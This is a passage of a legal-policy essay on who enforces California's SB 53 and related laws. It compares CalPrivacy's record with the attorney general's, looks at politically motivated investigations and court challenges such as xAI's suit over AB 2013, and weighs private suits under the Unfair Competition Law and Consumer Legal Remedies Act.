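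Alastair Mactaggart, the property developer whose earlier ballot campaign had prompted the legislature to pass the CCPA, then proposed Proposition 24. It kept the limits on private suits but created a public body devoted to privacy, the California Privacy Protection Agency, now known as CalPrivacy. More than 9.3 million people voted for the measure in November 2020, according to CalPrivacy's *Annual Report 2025*.

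The measure also gave the agency $10 million a year, adjusted for the cost of living, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. This makes it harder for legislators to weaken the law by cutting the agency's budget.

CalPrivacy can fine a company through its own administrative process, without first going to court. Its record since July 2023, when it gained enforcement powers, compares with the attorney general's over the same period as follows:

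| | Attorney general | CalPrivacy |
|---|---|---|
| Public CCPA cases | At least 8 | At least 7 |
| Penalties in those cases | About $21.7 million | About $6.5 million, leaving out Ford |
| Largest penalty | $12.75 million | Nearly $3 million |
| Cases against data brokers under the Delete Act | None in this count | About a dozen by May 2026 |

The California Privacy Protection Agency's early fines were smaller, at $632,000 for Honda and $345,000 for the clothing retailer Todd Snyder. A complaint from one consumer later led to a $1.35 million fine for Tractor Supply, a rural retailer (Orrick, *CPPA Imposes the Largest Administrative Fine to Date*, 2025). In February 2026 the agency fined PlayOn Sports $1.1 million, even though the company had begun to fix its practices before it learned of the investigation (*CalPrivacy Fines PlayOn Sports $1.1M for CCPA Opt-Out and Notice Violations*, on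 JD Supra). The agency has also acted against Ford (Bloomberg Law, *California Privacy Leader's Goal*, 2026).

CalPrivacy fined a data broker $116,490 in August, in part for requiring people who wanted to opt out to provide partial Social Security numbers (Orrick, *CalPrivacy fines data broker for alleged opt-out and registration violations*, 2026). FedEx received the largest fine, $3 million, in November for sharing website visitors' data with advertisers without telling the visitors (Law360, *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking*).

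A dedicated agency roughly doubled the number of public CCPA cases without making the attorney general less active. The agency and the attorney general also worked together on the General Motors case, along with four district attorneys. The Delete Act requires data brokers to register with the agency. The number of cases under that act is less impressive than it seems, because many concerned a failure to register, which is much easier to prove than a false statement.

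SB 53 has no equivalent to CalPrivacy. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) gives the act its lowest listed rating for governance because no dedicated body regulates developers. New York's office in the Department of Financial Services is closer to CalPrivacy, although it can fine developers only for registration violations. The district attorneys who helped with the General Motors case could join a case against an AI developer only under laws other than SB 53.

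### Staff and money for AI cases

The attorney general's office planned to enforce the CCPA on a fairly large scale. A 2019 state estimate put the cost at about $4.5 million a year and included 23 new positions. For SB 53, the Assembly's analysts expected enforcement staff to cost at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The low end of the SB 53 estimate would pay for roughly one person at CalPrivacy's average budget per position. The agency had 53 authorized positions in the year through June 2026, according to a February presentation by Chitambira, its deputy director of administration. Its budget for that year was $16.6 million, or about $313,000 per position. That average overstates the cost of a lawyer, because the budget also covers advertising and a website through which people can delete their data. But the complaint against OpenAI names eight lawyers below Bonta. If they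 worked on it full-time for a year, they would cost about $2.5 million at CalPrivacy's average.

CalPrivacy is also growing. *Administrative & Budget Update* (Chitambira, 2026) lists a budget of $19.7 million for the year beginning July 2026 and nine more positions. Fees and other income in the data brokers' registry fund provide 29 percent of the budget and most of the year's increase, so the agency could expand without much more money from taxpayers.

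Around the time SB 53 passed, California Attorney General Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, which gives no budget or number of posts. In 2026 his office announced an AI accountability program. New York's AI unit was still hiring in November, so it is too early to judge its size.

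### Checking a framework against conduct

Suppose an attorney general receives a tip that a developer skipped its biological-weapons test. A lawyer can read the developer's framework to see what the company promised. Someone who has trained or tested large models then has to find out which version the company tested, whether it changed the model before release, and whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out dangerous answers. A biologist may have to judge whether the questions measured anything useful. If the company claims that a technical fault left its records incomplete, a computer forensics specialist has to check that claim.

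Shen and colleagues distinguish between checking the precision and the recall of training-data disclosures. Checking precision means finding out whether the data a company disclosed really went into the model. Checking recall means finding out whether the company disclosed everything, which is much harder without knowing what might be missing. For safety disclosures, an investigator checking precision would verify that the tests in a transparency report took place, usually something the company's logs should show. An investigator checking recall would look for failed tests or incidents that the company left out. The gap between OpenAI's public count of incidents and the one it gave California is a recall problem.

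Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about SB 53 than ARI is. *Trust but Verify*, their Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the act as relying on companies to design their own risk management while it "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". But the act creates no inspectors and requires no outside audits, so ARI has the better argument about what it currently provides.

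The Carnegie report is more persuasive on what the state should do next. It recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also argues that early decisions about how detailed frameworks must be, and how officials sort incident reports, will shape the state's approach for years. Both decisions matter to an attorney general, who has little to enforce if a framework is vague and cannot start a case from a report that no one at the Office of Emergency Services has read.

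### Where the expertise could come from

CalPrivacy has shown that a state agency can hire technical staff. Its enforcement lawyers work alongside technologists with doctorates in computer science. But the technologists have mostly had an easier job than an AI investigator would. Their work includes examining practices that the public can observe, according to the agency's general counsel in the National Law Review.

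People who understand frontier models are also scarce, and AI companies want them. By the time the Carnegie report appeared, one of its writers had moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI. The state can compete for some of these people, but a small unit could lose much of its knowledge if one person resigned.

States can share the cost of enforcement. By the end of 2025, CalPrivacy and nine state attorneys general's offices belonged to a privacy consortium, according to the member list in CalPrivacy's annual report. Its members exchange information and coordinate investigations. In August 2026, 51 attorneys general reached a proposed $17 billion settlement with Meta (*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*). California and New York require nearly the same documents from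 the same few developers, so one team of experts could examine a developer's framework for both states, and each state could then seek its own penalty.

Private law firms that take a share of the recovery could provide money as well as staff. California's Supreme Court allowed this in 2010, early in the lead-paint litigation that became *People v. ConAgra*, as long as government lawyers kept control of the case. The arrangement would not suit a case seeking only SB 53's penalty, because a firm that received 20 percent of a maximum penalty would earn $200,000, which might not pay for its expert witnesses. It makes more sense for a large case under the Unfair Competition Law, though it also brings back the profit motive that supporters of public enforcement want to avoid.

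Illinois will require annual audits of large developers, and the auditors could do much of the checking before an attorney general becomes involved. Such a system can take years to build, as it has under California's privacy rules. In 2020, Proposition 24 called for cybersecurity audits, but CalPrivacy did not finish the rules until 2025, and the largest businesses do not have to certify their first audits until April 2028.

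## Political discretion and the courts: disputes in Missouri, Texas and California

An attorney general with enough lawyers and experts still has to decide which companies to investigate. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, one elected official in each state makes that decision, and might pursue or ignore a company for political reasons. Courts have dealt with politically motivated enforcement several times since 2023, but they can do much less when an attorney general chooses not to act.

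### Missouri's letters about a ranking of presidents

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, a Republican, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about how their chatbots had answered a request to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. In his announcement, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, he complained that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had put Donald Trump last despite his support for Israel. According to JTA's *Missouri's top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*, the chatbots had mentioned the slur "shylock" and the white nationalist Nick Fuentes.

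Bailey treated this as possible consumer fraud under the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act. He argued that the companies advertised their chatbots as neutral, so they deceived customers if they had trained the chatbots to favour one side. He demanded all internal records on how the companies selected, curated or censored inputs. He also suggested that they could lose the federal "safe harbor" for platforms that host other people's content.

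The theory was weak because a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and the First Amendment strongly protects opinions. Bailey also accused Microsoft's Copilot of giving a misleading answer, but did not list it among the chatbots that had ranked Trump last. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* noted that Representative Jim Jordan was attacking many of the same companies for suppressing too much, roughly the opposite fault.

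A weak legal theory can still pressure a company. None of the four companies had to reply in public, and any of them could have quietly changed how its chatbot discussed the president. An attorney general can also let such an inquiry lapse without announcing it. Bailey left office that September to help run the FBI, and the governor appointed Catherine Hanaway to replace him.

Missouri's act also allows private suits, but only by people who bought something and lost money as a result. A customer who merely disliked a chatbot's ranking of presidents could not sue, but Bailey could demand records without an injured customer.

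SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have been of little use to him, because a chatbot's answers about the president have nothing to do with catastrophic risk or a safety framework. An official with a partisan grievance would find a general consumer-protection law more useful, and every state already has one.

### Texas and Media Matters

Bailey had also joined an earlier dispute involving the social media company X. On November 16, 2023, Media Matters, a nonprofit that monitors conservative media, reported that X had shown big companies' advertisements beside antisemitic posts. X's owner, Elon Musk, promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit". Stephen Miller, an adviser to Trump, then posted that there were many conservative attorneys general, and Bailey replied that his team was looking into the matter.

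X sued Media Matters on November 20. The same day, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced an investigation of Media Matters under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. His office then issued a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena that an attorney general can use before filing a lawsuit, although the organisation had no significant ties to Texas. The demand covered Media Matters' funding, reporting process and communications about Musk's purchase of X.

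Media Matters sued Paxton in Washington, D.C., where it is based, and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stopped him from enforcing the demand. The federal appeals court there upheld the order in *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025). To win a retaliation claim, a plaintiff has to prove that:

- the First Amendment protected what the plaintiff did;
- the official retaliated in a way that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again;
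- the protected speech caused the retaliation.

There was unusually good evidence of Paxton's motive. His press release tied the investigation to the article and called Media Matters a "radical anti-free speech organization", and he urged other attorneys general to investigate it too. Media Matters also showed that, because of the demand, its editors declined to publish two articles by the reporter concerned and outside groups cut back their collaboration.

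But Paxton gave up any challenge to the second and third parts of the test by failing to argue them properly on appeal, and he argued too late that a retaliatory investigation is not something a person can sue over. The D.C. Circuit therefore did not have to decide what happens when an attorney general offers a believable innocent explanation. Judge Karen Henderson agreed with the result on a narrower ground. She thought Media Matters could sue over the damage to its relationships with other groups, but not over its own decision to hold back stories, because Paxton could not enforce the demand without going to a state court.

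An AI developer would find the legal test harder to pass. Suppose it had criticised the attorney general and then received a subpoena about a test of its AI that it had promised and apparently skipped. The criticism is protected speech, but the apparent failure to run the test is a good reason to investigate even without it. The developer would need evidence that the criticism was the real cause of the subpoena, and a careful official would not reveal that motive in a press release.

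The ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* notes that federal courts in Washington also blocked Missouri's investigation of the organisation. But these injunctions did not affect X's lawsuit. The First Amendment restrains governments, so Media Matters could not bring the same retaliation claim against a private company, however vindictive its motive. Some states have laws that help defendants get suits aimed at their speech dismissed, but allowing more private suits is not a cure for politically motivated enforcement, because a rival or an angry billionaire can use them too.

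### Challenging a subpoena in federal court

In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), the Supreme Court made it easier to bring an early challenge to an attorney general's demand for documents. First Choice is a religious nonprofit in New Jersey that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. The state's attorney general was investigating whether it misled clients and donors, and demanded 28 categories of documents, including the names, phone numbers and employers of some donors.

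New Jersey argued that the demand had not yet hurt anyone, because First Choice could ignore it until a state court ordered it to comply. The lower courts agreed and dismissed the case, but on April 29 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that asking for donors' names could discourage people from giving, so the injury began when the demand arrived. First Choice therefore had standing under section 1983, the federal statute that lets people sue state officials for violating their constitutional rights. The American Civil Liberties Union, which supports abortion rights, had backed First Choice's argument, according to WHYY's *Supreme Court sides with N.J. anti-abortion center raising 1st Amendment fears*.

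About 20 state attorneys general had warned that immediate federal suits would undermine a basic tool of state enforcement. Sidley's *Supreme Court's First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options* calls the ruling narrow because it depended on section 1983 and on an injury to First Amendment rights. King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) notes that the Court did not decide whether New Jersey's demand was lawful.

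Unlike a list of donors, most of what an attorney general would want from an AI developer, such as test logs and incident records, does not reveal who supports a cause. A developer would have a better argument against handing over its plans to lobby on a bill, and a trade association might resist naming its members.

A company that gets into federal court can still have its suit barred if a state court rules first. Law360 (2026) gives the example of VDARE, an anti-immigration group that sued New York Attorney General Letitia James in federal court over a subpoena. James asked a state court to enforce the subpoena and won there first. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that the state judgment barred VDARE's federal suit, even though VDARE had filed it earlier. A developer that fought a RAISE Act subpoena could face the same problem.

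Law360 suggests that *First Choice* may also lead some attorneys general to file enforcement lawsuits without a long investigation first, to avoid fights over subpoenas. This would work badly for safety disclosures because the company usually holds the evidence, and a state that sued on suspicion alone might lose before it saw the test records.

### xAI and California's training-data law

Musk's AI company, xAI, challenged a California disclosure law, AB 2013, before anyone had used it against the company. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to train any generative AI system they offer to the public in the state. The summary must cover twelve topics, such as where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information.

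Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no penalty clause. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that a legislative analysis identified the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) as a likely way to enforce AB 2013. The attorney general is therefore the most likely plaintiff, but local prosecutors and some private plaintiffs can also sue under the UCL and may be able to bring these cases too.

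xAI sued only Attorney General Rob Bonta, three days before the law took effect. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it made three arguments:

- AB 2013 destroys the value of trade secrets without compensation, which violates the Fifth Amendment's ban on taking private property.
- It forces the company to speak, in violation of the First Amendment.
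- It is too vague, because nobody can tell how much detail a summary needs. Vagueness invites arbitrary enforcement and pushes developers to disclose too much.

The vagueness argument is that an unclear law gives the attorney general too much discretion. If the law does not specify what counts as an adequate summary, the attorney general can accept one company's thin disclosure and sue another over a similar one. The risk exists under SB 53 too, since each developer writes its own framework and someone has to decide whether the developer followed it.

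Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his reasoning. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products. The state therefore had to show only that the law directly advanced a substantial interest and did not go further than necessary. If he had treated the summaries as ordinary speech, California would probably have faced a much stricter test. He thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could use the information. On vagueness, he noted that a precise list of topics follows the phrase "high-level summary", and that xAI used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" with ease in its own complaint.

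The state's win was tentative, because Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, of winning on free speech, and that evidence might later show that the summaries are of little use to consumers. xAI appealed, and at the November 18 hearing Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The appeals court had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI, and the law remains in force during the appeal.

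California could lose the appeal. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the same appeals court sided with Musk's social media company against a state law that required platforms to report how they defined categories such as hate speech. The court did not regard those reports as commercial speech.

SB 53 falls between the two laws. Like a training-data summary, a report on a model's safety tests is factual information about a product. But few customers choose a chatbot based on its risk of contributing to a catastrophe, so a developer could argue that its framework has little to do with selling the model. xAI would have a weaker trade-secret argument against SB 53, which allows redactions. The company published a frontier framework the day after it sued over AB 2013.

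The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually argues for more protection of speech, sided with the state. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws requiring accurate information about commercial products. xAI also sued Colorado's attorney general in April over that state's AI act, as Simpson notes in *xAI v. Bonta*.

### Blocking a law by suing its enforcer

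xAI could sue Bonta because of a 1908 decision, *Ex parte Young*. States are generally immune from private suits in federal court, but the Supreme Court allowed a suit to stop a state attorney general from enforcing an unconstitutional law. If he is the only person who can enforce it, one order against him makes the law useless against the plaintiff for as long as the order lasts.

Bonta is often the defendant in such cases. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) stopped him from enforcing a state law on the design of online services for children. But the same court's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) denied Meta and TikTok injunctions against him in August 2026.

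Texas showed how a legislature can avoid this. Its 2021 abortion law, SB 8, barred state officials from enforcing it and let almost anyone sue a person who performed or assisted a prohibited abortion, for at least $10,000. Clinics tried to block the law in *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021). The Supreme Court held that they could not sue the attorney general, because he had no enforcement power under SB 8 for a court to block, and that they could not sue state judges and clerks to stop them from handling cases. It let the clinics proceed only against some medical licensing officials, and the Texas Supreme Court then ruled that those officials could not enforce the law either. The clinics could raise their constitutional arguments only as a defence, after someone had sued them.

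In the earlier deterrence example, the expected sanction for skipping a test was $100,000 if only the attorney general could sue and $220,000 if private plaintiffs could sue as well. If there is a 30 percent chance that a court blocks the attorney general, the expected sanction falls to $70,000 under exclusive enforcement, but only to about $199,000 with private plaintiffs, because they would still sue over three in ten known violations when the attorney general could not.

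That probably overstates the advantage. An injunction against the attorney general does not bind private plaintiffs, but defendants would cite the ruling behind it, and lawyers paid only if they win would hesitate to take the case. The attorney general could also keep enforcing the law against other developers after one wins an injunction. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal courts generally have to limit an injunction to the parties who asked for it, so the winner's competitors would not automatically be protected.

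Companies also have a fair interest in an early ruling, because a developer that believes a disclosure law is unconstitutional can then go to court before it reveals a trade secret or risks a penalty. SB 8 denied clinics that chance, and many stopped providing abortions that the Constitution, as courts then read it, still protected. A legislature that wanted private suits over AI disclosures could also keep the attorney general as an enforcer, so that companies would have an official they could sue for an early ruling.

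### When the attorney general does nothing

Courts can stop an attorney general from investigating for a forbidden reason, but they will almost never order one to sue. An attorney general who ignores a developer's broken promises does not have to explain that decision to a judge.

The best-known evidence that lobbying can stop a case also comes from Missouri. In 2014 Eric Lipton of the New York Times described how companies and their lawyers courted attorneys general at resort conferences and through campaign donations. More than 30 states were then investigating the advertising of 5-hour Energy, a caffeine drink. At a conference in California, a lawyer for the company raised the investigation with Chris Koster, then Missouri's Democratic attorney general. Koster called his office, and Missouri withdrew.

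Companies can also donate to the Republican and Democratic associations that help elect attorneys general. Proving that a donation changed a particular decision is hard, because an office can always give a respectable reason for dropping a case. But SB 53's penalty covers only about five companies, all wealthy, and the AI industry has already spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political group funded by AI investors and executives, chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target in a congressional race.

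Lobbying can also start an investigation. Emails stolen from Sony in 2014 showed that lawyers for Hollywood studios had largely drafted a letter that Mississippi's attorney general sent to Google. An AI developer could similarly encourage an attorney general to investigate a competitor, and because there are so few large developers, the others could benefit considerably.

Pressure on an attorney general can also come from inside the state government. Techdirt, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in August 2026 that Governor Gavin Newsom had pressed California and 11 other states to drop an antitrust suit over Paramount's merger with Warner Brothers. Newsom cannot order Attorney General Rob Bonta to drop a case, because Californians elect the two separately, but he helps decide the budget of Bonta's office.

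The federal government has opposed state AI laws more openly. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and support in Congress for blocking state AI laws was weak in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But a state official might reasonably put off a doubtful SB 53 case to avoid giving the task force a good target or risking broadband money, which private plaintiffs do not have at stake.

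### Elections, other states and public records

Defenders of exclusive enforcement reply that voters can remove an attorney general who abuses or neglects the job. Forty-three states elect theirs, but New Jersey's governor appoints the attorney general, so voters there could respond to the *First Choice* investigation only indirectly, through the governor.

The timing in California and New York shows how loose this control is. Both states elected attorneys general on November 3, 2026. Bonta sued OpenAI thirteen days later, and James announced her AI enforcement unit the day after that, so voters could not take either decision into account. Neither office is on the ballot again until 2030. Voters also judge an attorney general on everything the office does, from crime to immigration, and few will choose a candidate because of an unpublished risk assessment. When voters do notice a case, they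 may reward the wrong thing; Bailey's letters were probably popular with many of the people who had elected him.

Other states are a stronger check on inaction. After Missouri abandoned the 5-hour Energy investigation, Washington could continue because it had its own consumer-protection law, and in 2017 a court ordered the drink's makers to pay about $4.3 million in penalties and legal costs. Likewise, once the RAISE Act takes effect, a developer that breaks its safety promises will escape enforcement only if the attorneys general of both California and New York decline to act. Cooperation between states does less to prevent abuse, because attorneys general of the same party can join a bad investigation, as Missouri's did with Media Matters.

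Public records can expose both kinds of abuse, though usually after the damage is done. Lipton relied heavily on emails he obtained through open-records requests, and a reporter could request correspondence between Bonta's office and an AI company's lobbyists in the same way. But California exempts the office's investigative files from disclosure, and SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports. If the state never sued over a skipped test, a reporter trying to find out why probably couldn't see what the developer had told the state or how investigators assessed it.

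## Private suits under California's Unfair Competition Law

If the attorney general doesn't act on a false safety statement, a customer can sue under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) for restitution and an injunction. The customer can argue that the developer violated the UCL by breaking SB 53, or that the statement was deceptive. Whether the first argument works is unsettled. The second doesn't depend on SB 53, but the restitution is usually small and hard to prove.

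### How borrowing works

In the leading case, *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), customers accused the bank of breaking the disclosure rules in the federal Truth in Savings Act. The dispute was over a $3 fee for enclosing cancelled checks with statements, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Rose et al. v. Bank of America*. The act had once let customers sue for damages, but Congress repealed that right effective 2001. The customers sued under the UCL instead, and two lower courts ruled against them because Congress had ended private enforcement.

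The California Supreme Court revived the case, for these reasons:

1. The UCL bans any unlawful business practice, so a business that breaks another law generally breaks the UCL too.
2. The customer's right to sue comes from the UCL, so it does not matter that the other law gives customers no such right.
3. The customer can win only the UCL's remedies, not the other law's damages or penalties, and so is not "enforcing" the other law.
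4. The suit fails only if another provision actually bars it or clearly permits what the business did.

The bank argued that the repeal was such a bar. The court disagreed because Congress had kept a clause preserving consistent state laws, and the UCL was one of them.

The court had reasoned the same way in 1998, when a private group sued the Lucky supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors, a crime that only public prosecutors can charge. The court let the suit go ahead over the objection of California's attorney general, who argued that it would turn criminal law into a source of private claims.

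In *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013), decided the same day as *Rose*, the court limited borrowing. After a fire at her commercial property, Yanting Zhang alleged that her insurer had advertised prompt payment of claims without intending to pay their true value. California's Unfair Insurance Practices Act bans such conduct, but the court had decided in 1988 that legislators wanted only the Insurance Commissioner to enforce the relevant section. The majority in *Zhang* wrote that nobody can borrow that section for this reason. Zhang could still sue, because false advertising and an insurer's bad faith are unlawful regardless of the act.

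Justice Kathryn Werdegar agreed that Zhang could sue, but thought the majority did not need to discuss borrowing violations of the insurance act, since Zhang had not tried to. Lawyers also disagreed about what the two decisions meant. UCL Practitioner's *Supreme Court reconfirms broad scope of UCL's "unlawful" prong* (2013) said they confirmed that plaintiffs can borrow a violation of any law. The law firm Seyfarth thought the court had adopted the defendants' rule but let the plaintiffs win through exceptions.

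### Whether SB 53 bars borrowing

The legislature can forbid borrowing, as it did in the California Consumer Privacy Act. Section 1798.150(c) of the Civil Code provides that nothing in the act can "serve as the basis for a private right of action" under any other law. A Sephora customer whose opt-out signal the company ignored therefore cannot sue under the UCL over that violation.

SB 53 has no such sentence. In section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code, "only" applies to the action for a civil penalty. The UCL also reserves civil penalties for public officials but lets private plaintiffs seek other remedies, so reserving a penalty does not imply a ban on every private suit. SB 53 also preserves rights and remedies under existing law, much like the clause that allowed the customers' case to proceed in *Rose*. Together, these provisions strongly support borrowing.

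A developer's best answer is *Zhang*, where the court did not find an express ban on borrowing in the insurance act either, but inferred one from the act's history and the problems that private suits had caused. The developer would add that Senator Scott Wiener used the words "No liability" to promote the July 2025 amendments, which inserted "only". It would also argue that the legislature considered private suits and chose who could bring them, because it gave certain employees a right to sue.

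The argument for borrowing SB 53 seems stronger than the argument against it. The insurance ruling relied on evidence that legislators had expected only an official to enforce the act, but the recorded debate over SB 53 contains almost nothing about private suits. Still, a judge who worried about thousands of plaintiffs challenging every framework could reasonably rule the other way. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and no court appears to have decided the question. Borrowing AB 2013, the training-data law, should be easier because it has no penalty clause that names the attorney general.

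Borrowing also lets the defendant use any defence in the borrowed law, so a developer could invoke SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A plaintiff who sues under the UCL's "fraudulent" ground avoids both that exception and the dispute over borrowing. SB 53 could still help such a plaintiff. Lily Li, a privacy lawyer, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that consumers could use companies' disclosures as evidence in suits over unfair and deceptive practices.

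Borrowing therefore matters most when a developer breaks SB 53 without deceiving anyone, for example by publishing its framework two months late. But the UCL also requires that the customer lost money, and it is hard to see how such a violation would cause that.

### Lost money or property

Until 2004, anyone could bring a UCL case on behalf of the general public without having been injured. Supporters of Proposition 64 complained that lawyers were filing frivolous suits against small businesses without having a client. Voters approved the measure, and private plaintiffs must now have lost money or property because of the practice they are suing over. A plaintiff who wants to recover money for other people must bring a class action.

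The required loss can be tiny. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), customers had bought locks allegedly mislabeled "Made in U.S.A." The locks worked, but the California Supreme Court held that the buyers had lost money if they would not have bought the locks, or would have paid less, had the label been accurate. The rule is stricter in New York, where the state's highest court held in *Small v. Lorillard* that a deceptive sale was not an injury in itself.

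A subscriber who chose a chatbot because of a false safety claim could sue in California. Someone who used the free version probably could not, and neither could a person who lives near the laboratory and fears an accident.

### Reliance and proof of falsity

The plaintiff must also have relied on the false statement. In *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009), the California Supreme Court applied this rule to smokers who sued over cigarette advertising. The statement need not have been the only reason for the purchase, and a court can infer reliance if the statement would have mattered to a reasonable buyer. In a class action, only the class representatives have to show reliance. *Kwikset* extended the rule to claims based on violations of other laws against false statements, so a plaintiff suing over a violation of SB 53's ban on misleading statements would also have to show reliance.

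Few subscribers read frontier AI frameworks, so a better plaintiff would be someone who saw the safety claim in an advertisement or on the sign-up page. A class action would need many such people. In *Mazza v. American Honda* (2012), a federal appeals court rejected a class of drivers who had bought cars with a collision-avoidance system, partly because many of them had probably never seen the advertisements that allegedly hid the system's limitations. A false sentence deep in a technical document would raise the same problem.

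Proving that the statement was false may be harder still. In *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio* (2003), a California appeals court held that private plaintiffs must prove an advertising claim false and cannot make the company substantiate it. The attorney general and certain other officials can demand the evidence behind a claim. A subscriber would therefore need a leak, a whistleblower or an official report to get started.

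### Restitution instead of damages

A UCL plaintiff who proves all this can get back only money that the developer acquired through the unlawful practice. If a subscriber hired a security consultant after learning that the model was unsafe, the developer would not have to reimburse the fee, because it never received that money. The judge has discretion to refuse restitution even after finding a violation.

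After the 2009 ruling in the tobacco litigation, the smokers went to trial and persuaded the judge that Philip Morris had advertised light cigarettes deceptively. They still got no restitution, because they could not prove that the cigarettes were worth less than they had paid, and an appeals court upheld that result in 2015. AI subscribers would have similar difficulty proving a loss if the chatbot answered their questions well and never hurt them.

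The UCL does not make the losing company pay the plaintiff's lawyers. A separate California statute lets a court award fees in some cases that benefit the public, but a lawyer cannot count on an award when deciding whether to accept a case.

### Arbitration clauses and class waivers

Some subscribers cannot join a class action because of the contract they accepted at sign-up. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator, and a class waiver makes each customer bring a claim alone. California courts used to strike down many such waivers. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a case over $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free, the US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode the California rule behind those decisions.

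In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms required individual arbitration in the United States unless a user opted out within 30 days, while Anthropic's sent disputes to the courts in San Francisco. Developers can change their terms, so customers who can now bring a class action may later lose that option.

Arbitration clauses cannot block every claim. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a clause that barred a customer from seeking an injunction for the public's benefit in any forum. A subscriber with an arbitration clause might therefore obtain an order to correct a false safety statement. Lawyers can also file thousands of individual arbitrations at once, because the company usually pays most of the fees. In 2020 a federal judge ordered DoorDash to arbitrate with about 5,000 couriers, which meant roughly $9.5 million in fees. Arbitration clauses do not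 bind the attorney general, who has not agreed to the chatbot's terms of service.

### The Consumer Legal Remedies Act

Subscribers who want damages can sue under another California statute, the Consumer Legal Remedies Act. It bans a list of deceptive practices, such as falsely claiming that a service has certain characteristics or meets a particular standard. A consumer can win actual damages, restitution, an injunction and sometimes punitive damages, and a losing company must pay the consumer's legal fees. Like the UCL, the act requires the consumer to have relied on the false claim.

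The Consumers Legal Remedies Act guarantees a winning class at least $1,000 in damages in total, but sets no fixed sum for each person. It covers only purchases for personal, family or household use, so a company that buys AI for its staff cannot sue under it. Judges have disagreed about whether software counts as a "good" or "service", although a chatbot subscription looks more like a service than a downloaded program does.

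Before seeking damages, a consumer must send the company a letter and wait 30 days. If the company offers an appropriate remedy in that time, the consumer cannot claim damages. A developer could therefore settle with a single subscriber for $240. Avoiding a class claim is harder, because the company must make the offer to every affected consumer it can reasonably identify. The waiting period resembles the 30-day period for fixing a breach that the legislature removed from SB 53.

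The Consumer Legal Remedies Act, which allows damages, matters more in federal court, where many large class actions end up. In *Sonner v. Premier Nutrition* (2020), the plaintiff dropped her damages claim shortly before trial and asked only for restitution. The federal appeals court denied it because she had not shown that damages would be inadequate. A subscriber in federal court may therefore have to rely on the act to recover any money.

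One consumer lawsuit over an AI company's marketing has already passed the first stage. In June 2026, customers alleged that Anthropic promised Claude Max subscribers five or twenty times the usage of a cheaper plan and provided far less, according to Law360's *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say*. In November, a federal magistrate judge narrowed the proposed class action but let it proceed because the advertising was "plausibly misleading" (Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*). Customers can sue over usage limits much more easily than over safety because they pay for usage directly and notice when it runs out.

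### A $20 subscription, alone and in a class

Suppose a developer states on its sign-up page that it tests every model for its usefulness to someone building a biological weapon. A subscriber reads this, pays $20 a month for a year, and then learns from a whistleblower that the developer skipped the test. A million other people bought the same subscription. The amount subscribers could recover depends mainly on what the safety claim was worth.

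| What the plaintiffs prove | One subscriber | Class of a million |
|---|---|---|
| The service was worth nothing without the test | $240 | $240 million |
| The claim raised the price by $1 a month | $12 | $12 million |
| The same, but only 2 percent of the million saw the claim | $12, if the subscriber saw it | $240,000 |
| The claim had no measurable effect on the price | $0 | $0 |

The figures are the same for restitution under the UCL and ordinary damages under the Consumer Legal Remedies Act, though a plaintiff might also recover punitive damages or compensation for other losses under the Act. A full refund is unlikely if the chatbot worked as a chatbot.

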